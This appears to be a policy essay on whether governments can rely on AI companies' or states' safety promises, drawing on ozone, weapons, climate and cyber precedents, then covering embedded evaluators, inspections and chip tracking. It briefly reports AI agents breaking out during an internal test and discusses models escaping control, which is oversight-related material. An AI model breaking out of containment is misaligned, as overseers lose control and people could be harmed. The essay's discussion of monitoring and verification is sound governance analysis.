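President Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. The coalition, by then called America Is All In, promised again to carry on. Michael Bloomberg, a former New York mayor and one of the coalition's leaders, said his foundation and other donors would cover the American share of the UN climate office's budget. Governors and mayors went to that year's UN conference in Brazil, but the federal government sent no senior officials.

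Some large companies had become less willing to take a different position from the president. In the weeks before Trump's inauguration, the six largest American banks left a UN-backed alliance whose members had promised to align their lending with climate goals. Many states and cities were more consistent, perhaps because they answer to their own voters.

### The Paris Call

President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration of nine principles, on 12 November 2018. The Council of Europe's *Paris Call on cyberspace* reports that more than 50 states and 130 companies and groups endorsed it at the start. Supporters promised, among other things, to make digital products more secure and to prevent interference in elections.

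Microsoft and Google signed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, but the Trump administration declined. The United States joined three years later, when Vice President Kamala Harris visited Paris (Axios, *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump*, 2021). State Department spokesman Price linked the decision to Biden's promise to renew American engagement with other countries, and said the Call was consistent with existing American policy (*The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, 2021). The change of president therefore explains the decision better than anything the companies did, although their signatures made it easy for Biden to join a text that American business already accepted.

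The Paris Call's practical effect is uncertain. Neither China nor Russia signed it, and although Microsoft could fix flaws in its own software, it could not stop a government from exploiting the ones it had missed. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* describes the Call as the best available way for governments, companies and others to work together on cyber norms, but Microsoft was a partner in that publication.

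### Where AI resembles these cases

The cases differ in whether companies had something else to sell, whether outsiders could check a company's promise, and whether a company could keep its promise on its own.

| Case | Was there a substitute product? | Could outsiders check? | Could a company keep the promise alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, from production figures and air samples | Yes, for its own factories |
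| Chemical weapons | Companies did not need one | Yes, through inspections | No, governments had to set up the inspections |
| Biological weapons | Companies did not need one | Only with difficulty | No, for the same reason |
| Climate | For some uses, such as electricity | Partly, from emissions reports | Only for its own emissions |
| Cyber security | No | Rarely | Only for its own products |

Politically, AI looks most like the ozone case. A few companies dominate production, and one of the leaders has asked for rules that its rivals distrust. European chemical producers suspected that DuPont had changed its mind because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Chinese commentators similarly suspect that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's lead. The Europeans' suspicion did not prevent a treaty, and they accepted a phase-out once they had their own substitutes.

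But DuPont could sell more expensive substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that slows down has less to sell and no such substitute. Mandatory testing would be closer to the CFC case, because developers that already test thoroughly could gain an advantage over those that do not. The ozone treaty is therefore a better precedent for common testing standards than for a limit on the pace of AI development. DuPont also expected harsh domestic rules if the talks failed, whereas the Trump administration is trying to remove the state laws that American developers already face.

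Banned chemicals are also much easier to detect than a secret training run. CFCs escape into the air, where any country can measure them. In 2018 the campaign group EIA presented evidence in *Update on CFC-11 Discussions at Montreal Protocol Meeting* that Chinese foam factories were using a banned CFC, and 60 countries backed a joint paper in response. A foreign government might spot a large data centre by satellite, but it could not tell from the images whether the centre was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

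In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons. The same chips can do harmless or dangerous work, and an inspector who saw enough to tell the difference might also learn how to copy the model. Anthropic has accepted evaluators inside the company, which the drug industry never offered. But it can choose which organisation to admit, and it would probably be far more nervous about a team that included Chinese officials. The chemical industry's experience suggests that governments should let developers help design inspections, with limits on what inspectors may copy or take away.

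The "We Are Still In" climate coalition is less relevant to AI safety than it might seem. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that California avoids emitting helps just as much whatever Texas emits, so a partial coalition is still useful. If the main danger in AI is one model escaping control, careful work by four developers gives little protection against a fifth. The coalition also didn't need the federal government's permission to continue, whereas the Commerce Department has already shown that it can stop an AI company from serving foreigners.

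The executives' speeches to the Security Council most resemble the Paris Call, since American companies again supported international cooperation that their president had refused. Signing the Call cost Microsoft and Google very little, whereas the inspections and delays that Amodei proposes would cost developers money. Waiting three years for a new president was tolerable for a list of principles, but it would be a long time to wait for rules on models that, by Amodei's account, could cause a disaster within a year.

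## Whose commitments should another government rely on?

A foreign government can usually rely on a developer to test its models and try to guard their weights. It needs the developer's home government to promise limits on military use, because the armed forces answer to that government, not to a supplier. Incident reporting requires commitments from both, since the company learns of an incident first but its government runs the official channels to other countries. Nobody has yet made a promise to slow AI development that another government could safely rely on.

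### The case for relying only on states

States can compel companies, but not the other way around. A state's promise can also cover developers that never made one themselves. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". Anthropic could not make OpenAI slow down. A state that breaks a binding promise also has to answer to the states it made the promise to, whereas a company usually answers only to regulators where it does business.

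Altman has argued much the same. Around the time of the G7 lunch in June, he warned, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. Executives seldom ask for less power, so the remark deserves some weight. But it is also convenient for OpenAI, because if governments fail to act and something goes wrong, the company can say that it asked them to act.

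Relying only on states is risky because a state may have the power to compel its companies but not want to promise anything, as is the case with the United States. In 2026, a foreign government that relied only on the US government's promises would have had almost no commitments on the testing of American models. A state's power to compel is also one of the main threats to a company's promises, as when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June.

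### The case for relying on companies

Developers have the models, computers and records, so they can act while governments are still negotiating. In January 2025 Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that voluntary pledges by American and Chinese companies could set a shared minimum standard, as "temporary scaffolding" until their governments built a permanent structure. He did not think pledges could replace regulation.

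Embedded evaluators show how quickly a company can act. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026, and by 15 October a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Governments would probably have needed years to negotiate a treaty with the same effect.

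OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they gave less access than Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, so outsiders should at least learn what they were unable to examine.

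According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it was living up to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A foreign government that had planned around Altman's words in September would therefore have got less than it expected within about two months, and it could not have pointed to any signed commitment that OpenAI had broken.

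Temporary arrangements can also give politicians an excuse not to create permanent ones. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded to the accord by saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The case for trusting neither without checks

Companies and governments both have reasons to break promises when nobody is watching. A foreign government has less need to guess at their sincerity if outsiders can check whether they did what they promised.

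The checks have to begin while a model is still being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, before there was a release to approve.

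A government that relies on checks, however, has to decide whether to trust the people who carry them out. In October, METR published a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

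Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that material withheld from publication can still be shown to a parliamentary committee. He is right, although committees do leak. If Anthropic refuses again, British legislators will have to take METR's word for what the missing passages contain. METR is more credible than Anthropic on this subject because it does not profit from selling the models, but legislators would still have to trust it.

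Refusing to rely on any unverified promise would also be risky. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model had escaped, Chinese officials would be foolish to ignore the warning until inspectors had confirmed it. Responding to a false alarm would take some effort, but ignoring a true warning might do far more harm. Verification matters most when a government would give up something valuable in return for the promise, or would suffer badly if the promise were not kept.

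### Wheeler's plan to enforce the companies' offer

Wheeler wants the G7 to accept the standards body that AI executives proposed in Évian, with two changes. Governments and civil society would help write the standards, under government oversight, and the standards would be enforceable. In his Brookings article of 1 July 2026, he argues that companies would prefer to keep to technical matters, which would spare them from following different rules in each country while letting governments appear to be doing something.

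His precedents come from finance. In 1989 the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A country that ignores them can end up on a blacklist, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision set new rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. (Wheeler says that G7 leaders created the committee after the crisis, but central bankers had set it up in 1974.)

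The companies' proposals differ on enforcement. On 14 July Hassabis called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that he would model it on the American financial industry's self-regulator, a private organisation that brokerages must join and that can fine or expel them. Three weeks earlier, Google's president of global affairs had suggested a weaker body, an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set standards and verify "voluntary audits" (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). A body that could expel a developer would come much closer to what Wheeler wants.

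Both proposals would put the United States in charge, so the other G7 members would again depend on Washington. Those members could enforce common standards without the United States by refusing to admit models that don't meet them. But British ministers already fear losing access to American models over a much smaller step.

China's absence is another problem. The G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto concluded that a framework without China has a doubtful claim to universal legitimacy. Money-laundering rules offer some hope, because China joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2007, eighteen years after the G7 founded it, but AI developers may move too quickly for governments to wait that long.

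Wheeler's standards would mostly govern how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. Governments could enforce all of these standards without learning anything more about which models are dangerous. His method is more useful for safety promises than his list of subjects is.

### Five questions to ask about a promise

A foreign official can compare promises from very different sources by asking the same five questions about each.

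1. Who can perform the promised act? A promise from anyone else is really a prediction.
2. Who can override it? An honest company may still have to obey an order from its government.
3. Who can see a breach? If only the person who made the promise can see one, the promise may fail long before anyone else finds out.
4. What would a breach cost? The cost should fall on whoever decides whether to keep the promise, and should be larger than what they would gain by breaking it.
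5. How long would the promise survive a change of leader or owner? New presidents revoke orders, and new owners may want faster growth.

The table applies these questions to an American developer that keeps its weights private.

| | Testing before release | Incident reporting | Protecting model weights | Limits on military use | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can perform it? | The company | The company, then its government | The company, with government help against spies | The armed forces | Each company for itself, or a government for all of them |
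| Who can override it? | Washington, by barring foreign testers | Washington, by keeping the report secret | The company, by publishing the weights, or Washington, by demanding a copy | The president | The company, or Washington, by pressing it to speed up |
| Who can see a breach? | The testers it promised to admit | Its staff and any victims | Perhaps only the thief | Very few people outside the military | Evaluators inside the company |
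| What would a breach cost? | Fines and lost trust | Small fines, but dangerous mistrust in a crisis | The company's most valuable asset | Diplomatic friction | Little, and the company might gain |
| How long would it last? | Probably years | Years if a law requires it, less if it depends on good relations | As long as the company makes its money by selling access | Until the next president, or less | Weeks or months |
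| Whose promise is worth relying on? | The company's | Both | The company's, for effort but not success | The government's, with caution | Neither's so far |

A promise to test is much more useful when it names the tester and the date. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Three months later, a Foreign Office minister assured an MP in a written answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the institute may test most models and miss one. But an official in another country who read only the minister's answer would overestimate how dependable British access is.

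Speed matters most for incident reports. According to The Decoder, the law Anthropic proposed in June would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, the same as California's limit. AI agents spreading through another country's networks could do their damage in far less time. The other country's government therefore needs the company to promise to report to its own government within hours, and that government to promise to pass the report on.

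Britain's own position was unclear enough after the Hugging Face attack that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asks what reporting requirements exist and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient.

A company's promise to protect its model weights is believable because the company has its own interest in keeping it, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying. But the company may be unable to prevent a theft. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that it would be enormously difficult to secure AI development against a determined state, which could bribe employees, hack the company or hide spyware in its hardware. A foreign government should assume that a rival power may eventually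 get a copy of the model, even if the developer is sincere.

A company can refuse to sell a model for military use, but it cannot control what an army does with a model it already has. Another government can rely more on the president's commitment, because he commands the people who would break it. But Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed about human involvement is too vague for another government to tell whether the agreement had been broken, and no inspector would see a breach.

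Promises to slow development fail on nearly every question. Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule is the most precise so far, but the company can drop it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car has to stop. Amodei disagrees, and wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A government that shares Häggström's fears would want a stop, which Anthropic has said it won't offer, and even a government that agrees with Amodei would get no assurance about OpenAI or Google.

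Some of the answers change for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. A promise to protect the weights no longer applies after release, but foreign officials can test the model themselves, so they depend less on the company's promise to test it. They would find it harder to tell whether the Chinese government had overridden the company's promises, because a ministry might give its order in private.

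### When a promise is worth relying on

Suppose Canada is deciding whether to let its hospitals use an American model. The developer promises to have every update tested first. Canadian officials think there is a 0.7 chance that the company will keep its word and a 0.8 chance that the US government will not override the promise. If these chances are independent, the probability that the promise holds is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

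On an invented scale, Canada gains 10 if the promise holds, loses 20 if it fails, and gets 0 if it stays away from the model. The expected value of relying on the promise is

0.56 × 10 − 0.44 × 20 = 5.6 − 8.8 = −3.2

so Canada should stay away, even though the promise will more likely hold than not. If inspection raises the probability to 0.8, the expected value becomes

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 − 4 = +4

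and Canada should use the model. The turning point is a probability of two-thirds. Canada should be willing to pay up to 4 for the inspection, and not 7.2, because without it Canada would simply stay away and get 0.

Inspecting the company may not be enough to reach 0.8. If the risk of an override stayed the same, the company would have to become perfectly reliable, since 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. An American guarantee against overrides would, by itself, raise the probability only to 0.7, for an expected value of +1. If the company and Washington both improved moderately, to 90 percent reliability each, the promise would hold with a probability of 0.81.

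The answer can also depend on the assumption that the two failures are independent. A company might break its promise for the same reason that its government would have intervened, such as a sudden fear of China catching up. If Washington intervened only when the company would have broken its promise anyway, the promise would hold with a probability of 0.7 and Canada should rely on it. If Washington intervened only when the company would otherwise have kept its promise, the probability would be 0.5 and the expected value −5. Canadian officials should therefore ask why each promise might fail before they multiply the probabilities.

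The size of the possible loss matters even more. If a failure would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, Canada would need the promise to hold about 99 percent of the time. No one can inspect a frontier developer well enough to justify that much confidence, so a government also needs its own defences against the worst dangers.

### Arrangements that combine both promises

Governments could sign an agreement that sets out what each must require of its companies, such as reporting a serious incident within a day and giving specified testers access. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, but no agreement between states does this for frontier AI. The US–China incident channel connects the two governments but places no published duty on developers.

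*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use existing safe applications. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their plan goes well beyond anything the US or Chinese government has offered to discuss.

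The White House accord brings a government and company duties together in one document. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and no other state is a party to it. Britain could embarrass a signatory by quoting the accord but could not demand that anyone carry it out.

#### Pledges that depend on other people's

A company might accept a burdensome duty if it knew that its rivals would have to accept it too. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A company can avoid the risk of slowing down alone by making a conditional pledge, a promise to slow down once certain others are bound to do the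 same.

Treaties often contain such conditions. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls had ratified it.

AI developers have mostly used conditions to reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic's recent figures suggest that a company could also commit to stricter safeguards on the condition that its rivals must adopt them too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted alone. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company would wait if its competitors had to do the same. Anthropic could pledge to adopt a 60-day wait as soon as a named group of governments required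 it of all developers. No leading developer is known to have made such a pledge. Tying it to a law rather than to rivals' promises would also reduce the antitrust risk.

#### Evaluators and inspectors

Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company chose its own. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. In its June proposal, it went further and suggested a system, not yet adopted, for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

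Foreign governments also have no right to hear from the evaluators directly. A developer could let METR or Apollo share their full findings in confidence with a few national testing institutes. Byrne's request to Anthropic is a small version of this, and the company's answer will be a useful sign of how much it will let evaluators share.

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, would replace the companies' chosen evaluators with government inspectors. Under their plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's leading developers. They could question staff, enter data centres and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything. Most of these records already exist, because companies log their experiments and monitor their employees. Inspectors could use the records to enforce a ban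 on AI systems doing AI research autonomously, or limits on the later stages of training.

As with biological weapons, the inspectors might learn the companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of them, and compare the plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. Unlike counting warheads, though, reading a developer's code might teach an inspector how to build better AI. Anthropic would not even show a British parliamentary committee the missing parts of one report.

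#### Keeping track of chips

A developer under inspection could still train a model somewhere else, so inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out, but no two governments are known to monitor each other's chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how outsiders might confirm where chips are, whether a known data centre is being used for a large training run, and whether a developer's test results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks. Some would be built into the chips, some would use separate equipment such as network taps and power sensors, and some would rely on people, including whistleblowers. A cheat who defeated one layer might still be caught by another.

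Choussat and Khoja argue that governments need not wait for this technology. Very few companies make advanced chips, so officials could demand their production and sales records, compare the total with what known data centres declare, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for missing chips. Smuggled chips and false declarations would make the count less exact, but a large hidden project would need enough chips to leave a noticeable shortfall.

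Chip records would help most with promises to slow development, because frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips. They would help little with limits on military use, because an army can run a finished model on far fewer.
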